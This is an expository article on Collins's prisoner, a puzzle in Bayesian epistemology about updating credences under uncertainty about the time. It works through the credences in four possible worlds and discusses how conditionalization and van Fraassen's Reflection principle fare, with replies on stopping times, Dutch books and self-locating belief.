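# Collins's prisoner: updating beliefs when you do not know what time it is

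## The two clocks, the light and what the prisoner should believe

Collins's prisoner is a thought experiment about how someone should revise his beliefs when he does not know what time it is. The philosopher John Collins devised it, and Frank Arntzenius published it in his 2003 *Journal of Philosophy* article *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*. It belongs to Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree and looks for the rules that degrees of belief should obey. The article presents five puzzles in which, Arntzenius argues, a perfectly rational person breaks one or both of two such rules. Collins's case is the third, and it is a variation on Arntzenius's own puzzle about a prisoner who has no clock.

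Collins gives his prisoner two clocks. Both run at the right rate, but when the story begins clock A reads 6 PM and clock B reads 7 PM. The prisoner knows that one of them is right but not which, and he thinks each is equally likely to be. He also knows that a fair coin determines whether the light in his cell goes out at midnight (heads) or stays on (tails), but he does not see how the coin lands.

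Midnight here means real midnight, whatever the clocks in the cell show. Arntzenius asks what the prisoner should think about the coin as the evening passes and the light stays on. Finding the answer takes only a little arithmetic, and the dispute is over what that answer implies for the two rules.

### Degrees of belief and the time of day

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 1/2 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard requirements on credences. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them should add up to 1. The credence in a broader claim should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true.

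A self-locating belief is a belief about when, where or who you are, such as "it is now 11:30 PM" or "I am on the wrong train". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he had not believed that it was him. Perry also imagined an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford, who can read his own biography and a detailed account of the building and still not know who or where he is.

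An uncentred proposition, such as "the coin landed heads", is a claim about what the world is like whose truth does not change with time. Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, calls such claims eternal. His example is a person's date of birth, whereas "today is March 1, 2016" is true only on that day.

Collins's prisoner is unsure about matters of both kinds. How the coin landed is an uncentred question and what time it is now is a self-locating one, and the clocks connect them. "Clock A is right" sounds like a remark about the time of day, yet it is uncentred: if it is true at all, it is true all night. And because the prisoner can always see clock A, his opinion of the clocks settles his opinion of the time. When clock A shows 10:30, his credence that it is now 10:30 PM equals his credence that clock A is right, and the remainder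 goes to its being 11:30 PM. Four possible worlds are therefore enough to cover everything that he is unsure of:

- W1: the coin landed heads and clock A is right
- W2: the coin landed heads and clock B is right
- W3: the coin landed tails and clock A is right
- W4: the coin landed tails and clock B is right

### The two rules

Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule for learning. On learning E and nothing more, your new credence in X should be your old credence in X given E. With P for the old credences and P′ for the new ones:

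P′(X) = P(X | E) = P(X & E) / P(E)

The rule applies only where P(E) was above zero. Suppose you have lost your keys and think they are equally likely to be in your coat, the car, the kitchen or the office. You search the coat and find nothing. The probability that they are in the coat drops to 0, and the probability for each of the other three places rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same procedure in two steps. You set the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiply the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The factor has to be common because finding the coat empty gives you no reason to change how likely the car is relative to the kitchen.

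Conditionalization never lowers a credence that has reached 1. This does no harm with claims like "the atomic number of lead is 82", but it causes trouble with claims whose truth changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-locating belief gives the example of a professor who has a meeting at noon. At 11:30 he is certain that it is not yet noon. If he updated only by conditionalizing, he would stay certain of this forever and miss the meeting. The worlds W1 to W4 raise no such problem, because the prisoner is in the same world all night.

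Reflection concerns your beliefs about your own future beliefs. Bas van Fraassen, who put the principle forward in 1984, held that your credence in X, given that your later credence in X will be p, should be p:

P(X | P′(X) = p) = p

If you somehow knew that tomorrow's forecast would leave you 80 percent sure of rain on Sunday, you should be 80 percent sure already. Usually you know only what you might come to think. In that case Reflection implies that your credence now should equal your expected later credence, which is the average of the values it might take, each weighted by how likely you think it:

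P(X) = Σ p × P(P′(X) = p)

Someone who thinks the forecast is equally likely to leave him 80 percent or 20 percent sure of rain should be 50 percent sure today. This formula follows from the previous one and the ordinary rule that P(X) is the sum, over all possible values p, of P(X | P′(X) = p) × P(P′(X) = p). By Reflection, the conditional credence equals p, so the sum is the average of the possible values p, weighted by their probabilities.

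People who plan to conditionalize have a reason to expect Reflection to hold for them. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, repeats van Fraassen's argument for this. Suppose you will receive exactly one of several possible pieces of evidence and conditionalize on it. Your expected later credence in X is then the sum of P(X | E) × P(E) over each possible piece of evidence E. By the law of total probability, that sum equals P(X), your current credence.

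The argument assumes that you will not forget anything. Halpern, a computer scientist, describes an agent who has just watched a coin land heads and knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result. She expects her credence in heads to be 1/2 by then, but she has no reason to adopt that credence today. Collins's prisoner, by contrast, has a sound memory and can see both clocks throughout, so forgetting cannot explain any violation of Reflection in his case.

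### The credences, hour by hour

The prisoner can always see the clock reading, which is the time clock A shows. He does not know the true time, which is the same as the clock reading if clock A is right and an hour later if clock B is right.

Real midnight therefore arrives when clock A shows 12:00 in W1 and W3, and when it shows 11:00 in W2 and W4. The light goes out at midnight only after heads, so it goes out when clock A shows 12:00 in W1 and 11:00 in W2, and it never goes out in W3 or W4. The prisoner needs only these facts and the starting credences.

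The prisoner starts with a credence of 1/2 that the coin landed heads and 1/2 that clock A is right. The coin toss is independent of which clock is right, so each of the four worlds gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Until clock A shows 11:00, the light is on in all four worlds, so seeing it on gives him no reason to change these credences.

At a reading of 11:00, he learns something whether the light goes off or stays on. If it stays on, he can rule out W2, because if the coin had landed heads and clock B were right, midnight would have come and the cell would be dark. W1 remains possible because midnight is still an hour away in that world, and W3 and W4 remain possible because after tails the light stays on whatever the time. His earlier credence that the light would still be on was 3/4, so his credence in each remaining world rises from 1/4 to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. Only one of the three is a heads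 world, so his credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Suppose instead that the light goes out as clock A reaches 11:00. That happens only in W2. The prisoner is then certain that the coin landed heads and that clock B is right, so he knows what time it is for the first time that evening.

If the light is still on when clock A shows 12:00, he can rule out W1 as well, because if the coin had landed heads and clock A were right, it would now be midnight and the light would have gone out. That leaves W3 and W4 with a credence of 1/2 each, so his credence in heads is 0. If the light goes out when clock A shows 12:00, he is certain of W1, because in W2 it would have gone out an hour earlier.

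| Clock A shows | Light | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | Credence in heads | Credence that clock A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 11:00 | On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| From 11:00 to just before 12:00 | On | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 12:00 or later | On | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11:00 or later | Went out at 11:00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12:00 or later | Went out at 12:00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

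His credence in heads should fall at 11:00 even though nothing has happened in the cell, because he had thought that something might happen then, and seeing that it didn't gives him information. For the same reason, a person whose friend has promised to ring by eight if the train is late will start to relax at five past eight.

The last column gives the prisoner's confidence in clock A. If the light stays on, his confidence rises to 2/3 at 11:00, because this rules out W2, one of the two worlds in which clock B is right. It drops back to 1/2 at 12:00, when W1, a world in which clock A is right, is ruled out too. He is then sure of tails and evenly divided between the clocks. His beliefs will not change after that, since the light will never go out and he has no other evidence about which clock is right.

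Halpern gets the same sets of worlds by a different method. For each thing the prisoner might see, he lists every moment, in every world, at which the prisoner would see exactly that. If clock A reads 11:30, clock B reads 12:30 and the light is on, three moments fit: 11:30 PM in W1, 11:30 PM in W3 and 12:30 AM in W4. If the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30 and the light is on, four moments fit, one in each world. (Halpern gives the credence in heads for the three-moment case as 2/3, which must be a slip for 1/3, since W1 is the only heads world of the three.) No world appears twice in either list, so the prisoner never has to divide a world's credence between two moments he cannot tell apart, as one must in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

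The fall in his credence in heads does not depend on his being evenly divided between the clocks at the start. Let q be his initial credence that clock B is right. W1 then begins at (1 − q)/2 and W2 at q/2. When the light is still on at 11:00 and W2 goes, the credence in heads becomes

((1 − q)/2) / (1 − q/2) = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

With q = 1/2 this is 1/3, as in the table. The even split keeps the fractions simple and makes the fall fairly large, but the result is below 1/2 for any q above 0, so any real doubt about clock A produces some fall. With only one chance in ten given to clock B, the prisoner's credence would still fall to 9/19, or about 0.47.

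### True time and the start of the evening

At the start of the evening, the prisoner can work out the whole table and calculate what he should expect to believe later. There is a 3/4 chance that when clock A shows 11:30, the light will be on and his credence in heads will be 1/3, and a 1/4 chance that the light will be out and his credence will be 1. His expected credence is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as his credence now. When clock A shows 12:30, his expected credence is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1, which is also 1/2. As long as he dates his later beliefs by clock A, his expected credence in heads equals his current credence, as Reflection requires.

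Arntzenius dates them by the true time. He calls the start of the story "6 PM", which is correct only if clock A is right. If clock B is right, the story starts at 7 PM. Halpern, restating one of Arntzenius's formulas, writes 7:00 instead of 6:00. There is some reason to prefer 7 PM, since at that hour the prisoner has both clocks in front of him in all four worlds.

The label makes no difference to the starting credences. They are 1/4 each from the first moment until clock A shows 11:00, so the prisoner's state of mind is the same at 6 PM and 7 PM. Late in the evening the difference between true time and clock reading does matter, because the prisoner can be on different rows of the table in different worlds at the same true time. Arntzenius argues that this makes Reflection fail at 11:30 PM.

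## Checking whether he can trust his later beliefs

Arntzenius tests Reflection at 11:30 PM, half an hour before real midnight. If clock A is right, it shows 11:30 at that moment, the light is on, and the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/3. If clock B is right, clock A shows only 10:30 and his credence in heads is still 1/2. At the start of the evening he thinks each clock equally likely to be right, so his expected credence in heads at 11:30 PM is

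1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12.

His credence in heads is 1/2 at the start, so he can foresee that it will on average be 1/12 lower at 11:30 PM, even though he does not expect to forget anything or reason badly.

Suppose the prisoner learned at the start that his credence in heads at 11:30 PM would be 1/3. He could infer that clock A is right, since otherwise his credence would still be 1/2 at that hour. The coin toss is independent of the clocks, so his credence in heads should stay at 1/2, but by the conditional form of Reflection it should be 1/3.

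Arntzenius points out a second failure, which concerns the clocks. At 11:30 PM the prisoner's credence that clock B is right will be 1/3 if clock A is right and 1/2 if clock B is right. So if his later credence is 1/3, clock B must be wrong. His present credence that clock B is right, given that his later credence will be 1/3, is therefore 0.

The same calculation for the rest of the night gives a slightly surprising pattern:

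| True time | Credence in heads if clock A is right | Credence in heads if clock B is right | Expected credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 11 PM | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 11 PM to just before midnight | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Midnight to just before 1 AM | 1 or 0 | 1 or 1/3 | 7/12 |
| 1 AM or later | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1/2 |

In the hour after midnight, he is certain of heads in both heads worlds because the light has gone out. In W3 his credence in heads is 0. In W4 it is 1/3, because clock A has just reached 11:00 and he thinks midnight may still be ahead. His average credence in heads across the four worlds is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1/3)/4 = 7/12. So he should expect to be less confident of heads in the hour before midnight than he is now, and more confident in the hour after.

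### Half past eleven by clock A

If the prisoner dates his later beliefs by clock A instead, his expected credence in heads at 11:30 is 1/2, as the earlier calculation showed, the same as his credence at the start. The conditional form of Reflection holds too. If his credence will be 1, the light will have gone out and the coin must have landed heads. If it will be 1/3, the actual world is W1, W3 or W4, which are equally likely, and only one of them is a heads world.

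The two calculations differ only in when they sample his beliefs. As clock A reaches 11:00, his credence in heads falls by 1/6 in three of the four worlds and rises by 1/2 in the fourth, W2, where the light goes out. Each world has a probability of 1/4, so the expected change is zero. At true 11:30 PM, the light is still on in every world, so his credence has not yet risen in any of them, but it has already fallen by 1/6 in W1 and W3. The expected fall in his credence is therefore 2 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/12.

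### Stopping times

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) replied to Arntzenius in *Stopping to Reflect*. The title alludes to stopping times in probability theory. A stopping time is a moment for which the agent can always tell, from the information he has so far, whether it has arrived. A gambler can plan to leave the table after his third win, because he will know when he has won three times, but he cannot plan to leave just before his first loss, because he will not know that the loss is coming.

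The prisoner can tell when clock A shows 11:30, so that is a stopping time for him. True 11:30 PM is not a stopping time, because he can't be sure when it has arrived. At that moment, his credence that it is 11:30 PM is 2/3 if clock A is right and 1/2 if clock B is right. Schervish and colleagues consider an agent in this position. His information forms a filtration, which means that he never loses any of it, and he conditionalizes between now and later. But when "later" comes, his credence that it has come is strictly between 0 and 1.

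Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, derives the result that a rational agent's current credence should equal his expected credence at a future time T. T may vary with how things turn out, as long as whether it has arrived depends only on data gathered up to T. The derivation starts from the fact that a conditionalizer's credences form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. It then applies Doob's optional sampling theorem, by which a martingale's expected value at a stopping time such as T also equals its present value, provided there is some limit on how long you might wait.

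To see why the theorem holds, imagine that the agent freezes his credence when T arrives. At each step before that, he can tell from the information he has whether to freeze. If he freezes, his credence stops changing, and if he goes on, its expected change at the next step is zero because he conditionalizes. The expected change is therefore zero at every step, and so is the expected total change over any limited number of steps.

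The argument fails if the decision to freeze depends on something the agent does not know. When the prisoner sees a clock reading of 10:30, "freeze at true 11:30 PM" means "freeze now if clock B is right, and wait another hour if clock A is right". He cannot follow that instruction because he does not know which clock is right. Someone outside the cell who followed it for him would let his credence keep changing only in W1 and W3, where it is certain to fall.

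Pruss's example is a scientist with a pet theory and money for a dozen experiments. She reports her data honestly but resolves to stop as soon as the results confirm the theory. Her expected credence in the theory when she stops equals her credence now, because she can always tell from her results so far whether to stop. This is so even though Pruss thinks her plan is crooked, and it does look like a way of rigging what she will end up believing. Checking the prisoner's credence at 11:30 PM looks much more innocent, but it produces a bias.

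The condition is sufficient for Reflection but not necessary. True 10 PM is not a stopping time for the prisoner either, because he cannot tell it apart from 9 PM or 11 PM, depending on what clock A shows. Reflection still holds at that hour because his credences have not yet changed in any of the four worlds.

### How much of Reflection the reply saves

As van Fraassen stated it, Reflection concerns the agent's credence at a later time, and 11:30 PM is a later time. The formula does not require that he be able to recognise that time when it comes. Adding this requirement means giving up the principle in its original form, and to that extent Schervish and colleagues concede Arntzenius's point. They contend that neither conditionalization nor Reflection is mandatory for a rational agent, and they do not present themselves as defenders of the original principle.

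The principle that remains is still usable. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, a paper on a paradox about a betting game, distinguishes "naive" formulations of Reflection from "apparently valid" ones, for which it cites Schervish and colleagues. It argues that a player violates even the apparently valid versions if she gives herself a 1/36 chance of losing when she bets, although she knows that her credence in having lost will be at least 9/10 once the game is over. Halpern interprets Reflection slightly differently from Arntzenius and finds that, on his definition, it does not fail in Collins's case.

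These authors agree about the prisoner's credences, so part of the dispute is over which principle deserves the name. The restriction also makes little difference in ordinary life. Someone with a watch he trusts completely can recognise every hour as it comes, so for him the restricted principle covers every hour that the original did. The two principles differ only for people who are unsure of the time, and the original leads them to the wrong credences.

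Another way to repair Reflection leaves 11:30 PM within its scope. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines that you are waiting for a train without a watch. You are 50 percent confident that it will ever come, and you are sure that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After fifty-five minutes you will suspect that the hour may already be up, and your confidence will have dropped to, say, 40 percent. You can foresee this drop, but it gives you no reason to be only 40 percent confident now. Elga proposes deferring to what you will think after fifty-five minutes *given that* exactly fifty-five minutes have passed.

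For the prisoner, that means looking at his later credence in heads given that it is 11:30 PM. If clock A is right, it shows 11:30, and he cannot rule out W1, W3 or W4. Given that it is 11:30 PM, only W1 and W3 remain, so his conditional credence in heads is 1/2. If clock B is right, he cannot rule out any of the four worlds. Given that it is 11:30 PM, only W2 and W4 remain, so his conditional credence is again 1/2. This matches his credence at the start. The second failure also disappears, because when clock A shows 11:30, his credence that clock B is right, given that it is 11:30 PM, is 0.

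Elga describes cases like the train as a loss of information about what time it is. That description fits the passenger better than it fits Collins's prisoner, who was unsure of the time from the beginning and can measure exactly how much time has passed. The repair works for both because it requires only that they be unsure of the time later on.

### A bookie who knows the time

Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable when each is offered, but that together lose him money whatever happens. A bookie can easily construct one for the prisoner. At the start, the prisoner pays 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. He also accepts a bet that wins him 1/12 if clock A is right and loses him 1/12 if clock B is right. At true 11:30 PM, the bookie buys the ticket back at the prisoner's current credence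 in heads. The prisoner considers all three transactions fair.

| | Clock A is right | Clock B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Bets on the clocks | +1/12 | −1/12 |
| Sells the ticket at 11:30 PM | +1/3 | +1/2 |
| Total | −1/12 | −1/12 |

How the coin landed makes no difference, because he no longer has the ticket. The size of the loss agrees with van Fraassen's general recipe, which *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out. In that recipe, the agent's net gain is d(r − n), where r is a possible later credence in X, d is his present credence that he will have that later credence, and n is his present credence in X given that he will. For the prisoner and heads, this is 1/2 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −1/12.

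But the bookie has to arrive at 11:30 PM whichever clock is right, so the bookie must know the time, and the prisoner does not. Suppose the prisoner knows that this bookie always calls at 11:30 PM. He can then work out the time from the visit. If clock A shows 11:30 when the bookie arrives, clock A is right, only W1 and W3 remain possible, and the prisoner asks 1/2 for his ticket. If clock A shows 10:30, clock B is right, W2 and W4 remain, and he again asks 1/2. Either way, he gets back what he paid for the ticket and is left with the bet on the clocks, which he may win or lose.

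A bookie who had to rely on the prisoner's clocks could not guarantee himself a profit either. If the bookie called when clock A showed 11:30, the prisoner would lose 1/6 on the ticket in three worlds and gain 1/2 in the fourth. That gamble is fair by the prisoner's initial credences, and adding other fair bets at the start would not make him lose in all four worlds.

The loss is therefore weak evidence that the prisoner is irrational. Someone who has already seen a race can take money from people who have not, however sensible their opinions about the horses. David Lewis's Dutch book against people who fail to conditionalize is more troubling because the bookie needs no such advantage. His final offer depends on whether the agent has learned E, and the agent knows whether he has learned it. The prisoner's bookie has to keep his timetable secret, because the prisoner could avoid the loss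 if he knew it.

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla raises a different objection to van Fraassen's argument. The loss is certain only if the bookie can never be mistaken about the agent's credences. If the bookie wrongly believes that the agent's later credence is not r, he will not offer the last bet, and the agent may gain overall. This objection is good in general, but it has little force in the case of Collins's prisoner, because anyone can calculate the prisoner's credences from clock A and the light.

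### Incoherence, self-doubt and the prisoner

Briggs accepts that Reflection has counterexamples but still wants to keep Lewis's argument for conditionalization. In one counterexample, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug called LSQ that will make you 99 percent sure that you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection implies that you should already be 99 percent sure. Briggs replaces the principle with Qualified Reflection, which applies only if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that the evidence you conditionalize on will be true. You cannot be certain of both if you expect to take LSQ.

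The prisoner can trust his later beliefs. If clock A is right, he will have learned by 11:30 PM that W2 is false; if clock B is right, he will have learned nothing about the four worlds. What he learns will be true, and his credences in the four worlds will be those that conditionalization gives, yet he violates Reflection.

The prisoner is not a counterexample to Briggs's proof, because the proof also assumes that the bodies of evidence the agent might have at the later time form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. His evidence meets this condition when clock A shows 11:30. Either the light has gone out, which leaves W2, or it is on, which leaves W1, W3 and W4. His evidence fails the condition at true 11:30 PM because the two bodies of evidence he might have overlap. One leaves W1, W3 and W4, while the other leaves all four worlds.

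The proof relies on the partition at the step that treats learning a proposition as equivalent to its being true. In W4 it is true that W2 is false, but the prisoner has not learned this by 11:30 PM, because clock A shows only 10:30. His credence in heads is 1/3 given that W2 is false, but 1/2 given that he will have *learned* this by 11:30 PM, since he will have learned it only if clock A is right.

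Huttegger (2024) proves a theorem in *Superconditioning* that fits this diagnosis. A conditioning model can represent a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. The prisoner's possible credences in heads at 11:30 PM are 1/3 and 1/2, and a weighted average of these equals his initial credence of 1/2 only if 1/3 gets zero weight. He can reach either credence by conditionalizing, but the two are not alternative outcomes of one experiment.

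Briggs offers a second principle, Distorted Reflection, for people who do not fully trust themselves. Your credence in X, given that your later credence will be r, should be r − D, where D measures how far you expect r to exceed the credence your evidence will support. The formula follows from the probability calculus, so the prisoner satisfies it. When r = 1/3, his D is −1/6, so his credence in X is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. But Briggs interprets D as an expected departure from conditionalizing on true evidence. The prisoner expects no such departure, and his D comes entirely from the choice of moment.

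This causes difficulty for Briggs's broader account of what Dutch books reveal. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because his beliefs are not all true in any possible world, but someone who believes *that he believes* both may simply be wrong about himself. To tell which fault a Dutch book exposes, Briggs takes the bets the agent actually makes and asks how they would pay out in other worlds, including worlds where he would have had different beliefs. If they lose money in all of them, he is incoherent. By this test, failing to conditionalize is incoherence, while violating Reflection is self-doubt, a suspicion that one will fail to conditionalize.

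Van Fraassen's version of the book for the prisoner starts with an even-money bet on heads that is off if clock B is right, and the same bet on the clocks. If his credence in heads is 1/3 at 11:30 PM, he then sells the bookie a ticket on heads for 1/3. When clock A is right, he makes all three bets and loses 1/12. But for all he knows he is in W4, where the same three bets would earn him 1/4. There the first bet is off, he loses 1/12 on the clocks, and he keeps the 1/3 that the bookie paid for a worthless ticket. So he is not incoherent by Briggs's test. He is not self-doubting either, because he is certain that he will conditionalize. Briggs's two categories seem to leave out people who fully trust their own reasoning but are unsure of the time.

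*Diachronic Dutch Books*, a reply to Briggs, raises another objection to the test. Suppose an agent who violates Reflection will know at the later time whether her credence is r. Worlds in which her credence is not r then conflict with her evidence and no longer count, so she loses money on the bets in every world that still counts. She is therefore incoherent according to the test, even if she only suspected that she might forget what she had for dinner and in fact remembers it perfectly. The paper concludes that the test is unsatisfactory and that the Dutch book arguments for the two rules either both succeed or both fail.

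That objection does not apply to the prisoner. When clock A shows 11:30, he knows that his credence in heads is now 1/3. But he does not know that his credence *at 11:30 PM* is 1/3, because for all he knows it is 12:30 AM, in which case his credence an hour ago was 1/2. W4 therefore remains open to him.

The same point affects a result by Jonathan Weisberg, which Briggs describes as very similar to Qualified Reflection. Weisberg's 2007 article shows that van Fraassen's route from conditionalization to Reflection conflates the opinions an agent might actually come to hold with those he thinks he might hold. Someone may in fact conditionalize reliably and still doubt that he will. To make the two sets of opinions match, Weisberg assumes, among other things, that the agent is certain he will know his own credences at the later time. For the prisoner they already match, since he can list his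 possible later credences correctly. Whether he meets Weisberg's assumption depends on how the later time is described. He will always know what he believes "now", but at 11:30 PM he will not know what he believes "at 11:30 PM".

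## Checking whether he updates by conditionalization

When clock A shows 6:00, the prisoner is certain that it is now 6 PM or 7 PM. An hour later his credence in that claim is only 1/2, because it is then 7 PM if clock A is right and 8 PM if clock B is right. By the time clock A shows 8:00, he is certain that the claim is false. Conditionalization can't take him from his initial certainty to either later credence, since it makes certainties permanent, as Meacham points out in *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010).

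Arntzenius calls this kind of change, in which a person's credences about the time move forward as time passes, "shifting". Shifting doesn't depend on any particular observation. Spohn remarks that he could close his eyes and ears on Thursday and still rightly believe, a day later, that it was Friday.

The prisoner updates his beliefs about the coin by conditionalization, although he doesn't update his beliefs about the time that way. He reaches his credence of 1/3 in heads by conditionalizing on the claim that the light is on when clock A shows 11:30. This claim is uncentred because it is either true all night or false all night.

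Several philosophers have built this division into a rule. Wolfgang Schwarz, who rejects the rule, calls it Indirect Conditionalisation and lists Halpern, Elga, Meacham and Briggs among its defenders. You first conditionalize on the strongest uncentred claim that follows from your evidence. Then, in each world that remains, you move "now" to the moment when the evidence is true. For the prisoner at a reading of 11:30, the first step rules out W2, and the second is easy because clock A shows 11:30 only once that night.

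Another theorem of Huttegger's covers the whole night. Suppose there is one set of credences someone might have at one stage and another set they might have at a later stage. Conditionalization within a single space of possibilities can produce both sets if and only if the starting credence is a weighted average of the credences in each set. The prisoner's credence in heads will be 1/3 or 1 when clock A shows 11:30, and 0 or 1 when it shows 12:30. His starting credence of 1/2 is a weighted average of each pair, with the weights worked out earlier.

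### The prisoner without a clock

In Arntzenius's own version, the prisoner knows that it is 6 PM when the guards lock him in, but he has no clock. The arrangement with the coin and the light is the same. He stays awake, and apart from the light he has only his imperfect inner sense of time to go by.

His credences about the time both shift and widen. In an example from Bradley (2007), *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, the prisoner might be 80 percent sure at 7 PM that it is within ten minutes of seven, but only 50 percent sure at 11 PM that it is within ten minutes of eleven. Arntzenius calls this widening spreading, and it looks like the reverse of conditionalization, because conditionalizing can only rule out possibilities, whereas the prisoner began with one hour in mind and now takes a range of hours seriously.

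The uncertainty of Collins's prisoner about the time never spreads in this way. The two times he considers possible are always exactly an hour apart, and he is no less sure of the time at 10 PM than he was at the start. Reflection still fails for him at 11:30 PM, so spreading uncertainty can't be what makes it fail.

The same piece of algebra fits both prisoners. Let q be the credence that midnight has passed which a prisoner would have if he ignored the light. The coin has nothing to do with how fast the evening seems to go, so his credence that midnight has passed *and* the coin landed heads is q/2. In that case the cell would be dark. Seeing the light on therefore removes q/2 and leaves 1 − q/2, of which tails accounts for 1/2:

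P(tails | light on) = (1/2) / (1 − q/2) = 1 / (2 − q).

This is 1/2 when q = 0 and rises to 1 as q rises to 1. A man with a poor sense of time will begin to suspect, some time before midnight, that midnight has already passed. From then on, if the light is on, he leans towards tails, and he could have predicted at 6 PM that he would.

In Spohn's example, the prisoner at 11 PM, going by his sense of time alone, has a credence of 1/9 that it is 9 PM, 2/9 that it is 10 PM, 3/9 that it is 11 PM, 2/9 that it is midnight and 1/9 that it is 1 AM. In Spohn's version the light goes out a minute before midnight, so midnight and 1 AM are both too late for heads. That makes q = 1/3, and his credence in tails on seeing the light is 3/5. Seeing the light also raises his credence that it is still before midnight from 2/3 to 4/5. For Collins's prisoner at a clock reading of 11:30, q is 1/2, because midnight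 has passed if clock B is right. His credence in tails is then 2/3, as before.

By 1 AM the clockless prisoner's sense of time has become vaguer, and Spohn's assumptions make q equal to 31/36. If the prisoner looks at the light only then, his credence in tails becomes 36/41, or about 0.88. Spohn next supposes, more naturally, that the prisoner also saw the light on at 11 PM, and gets 6/7, or about 0.86. This appears to be a slip. A light that has gone out stays out, so seeing it on at 1 AM already implies that it was on at 11 PM, and the earlier look can't make a difference to his credence at 1 AM. Spohn's second calculation treats heads and tails as equally likely after 11 PM, although the first look has already raised tails to 3/5. If the prisoner carries that 3/5 forward, he has a credence of 1/12 left for "heads, and not yet midnight", and his credence in tails after the second look is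 (3/5) / (3/5 + 1/12), which is again 36/41.

### Felt time as a clock

Bradley discusses the clockless prisoner because the case seems to refute a principle he wants to defend, the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. According to this thesis, gaining or losing a self-locating belief about which you were never uncertain should not affect your credence in any uncentred claim. For example, if you are on a rollercoaster, you may be certain that you will reach the top of the loop. When you do, you acquire a new self-locating belief, "I am at the top", but that gives you no reason to change your mind about anything else. The prisoner looks like an exception because he becomes more confident of tails even though nothing seems to happen to him except that the hours go by.

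Bradley answers that the prisoner learns an uncentred fact after all. Suppose the prisoner can tell by introspection how many units of felt time he has spent in the cell. At 11:45 PM he has counted eight units and the light is still on. At 6 PM he did not know that the light would be on after eight units of felt time, and now he does. This was certain given tails and less than certain given heads, so conditionalizing on it raises his credence in tails. In Bradley's example it rises to 60 percent, so at 6 PM he must have thought the light had a 2/3 chance of lasting eight units given heads.

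The prisoner must not know how long a unit is, or he would have an exact clock in his head. He also can't be sure at 6 PM that he will ever lean towards tails because, as Bradley points out, the light might go out at the first moment he thinks midnight could have passed. If he dates his later beliefs by felt time, his expected credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, as it does for Collins's prisoner if he dates them by clock A. In *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, Bradley (2011) again defends the view that acquiring a belief about the time should not change uncentred beliefs in an important range of cases.

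Arntzenius anticipated this reply. In a footnote to the original article he considers a prisoner with an inner clock of this kind, observes that it would turn the puzzle into Collins's, and dismisses it as psychologically implausible. The two cases are closely alike. Felt time would play the same role as clock A, giving the prisoner a reading that he always has but doesn't know how to convert into the true time. It could also account for the spreading. Suppose his inner clock runs steadily but may be up to ten percent fast or slow. After one hour it could be wrong by six minutes, and after six hours by thirty-six. His uncertainty about the time would grow because he would be unsure all night of the same uncentred fact, how fast his inner clock runs.

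It is unclear whether people have anything like this in their heads. Someone who has lost track of time usually has a vague impression that it is late, and couldn't tell eight units from seven and a half. But Bradley may not need a number. Schwarz notes that if you are certain that nobody has exactly your present experiences at any other time, you can translate every self-locating claim into an uncentred one. "The light is on now" becomes "the light is on when someone has experiences like these". The prisoner's memories of the evening so far might make his present experience distinctive enough. But he would also have needed an opinion at 6 PM about how likely he was to have that experience with the light on, given heads and given tails, and it is hard to believe that anyone has opinions that detailed.

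Arntzenius's complaint therefore has some force against Bradley's account of the original prisoner, but none in Collins's case, where the prisoner can see clock A and can work out his credences for each reading in advance. He still has to give up his certainty that it is 6 PM or 7 PM, but Bradley accepts that too, and calls such changes belief mutation.

### Shifting first, then looking

Spohn gives a rule that covers both kinds of change and doesn't need felt time to be an exact reading. The first step deals with the passage of time. If P(now = t) is your earlier credence that it is time t, and p′(z) is your credence that an interval z has passed since then, your new credence that it is time t′ is

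P′(now = t′) = Σ P(now = t) × p′(z),

where the sum runs over every combination of t and z that adds up to t′. Suppose you were unsure whether it was June 6 or June 7, and are now unsure whether one day or two have gone by. There are two ways for today to be June 8, and you add their probabilities together. Your credences spread if you are unsure of the interval, and merely shift if you are sure of it. The second step is to conditionalize on what you observe.

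Spohn puts the shift before the observation because observation corrects the sense of time. If you shifted after looking, you would reintroduce the errors of your inner clock.

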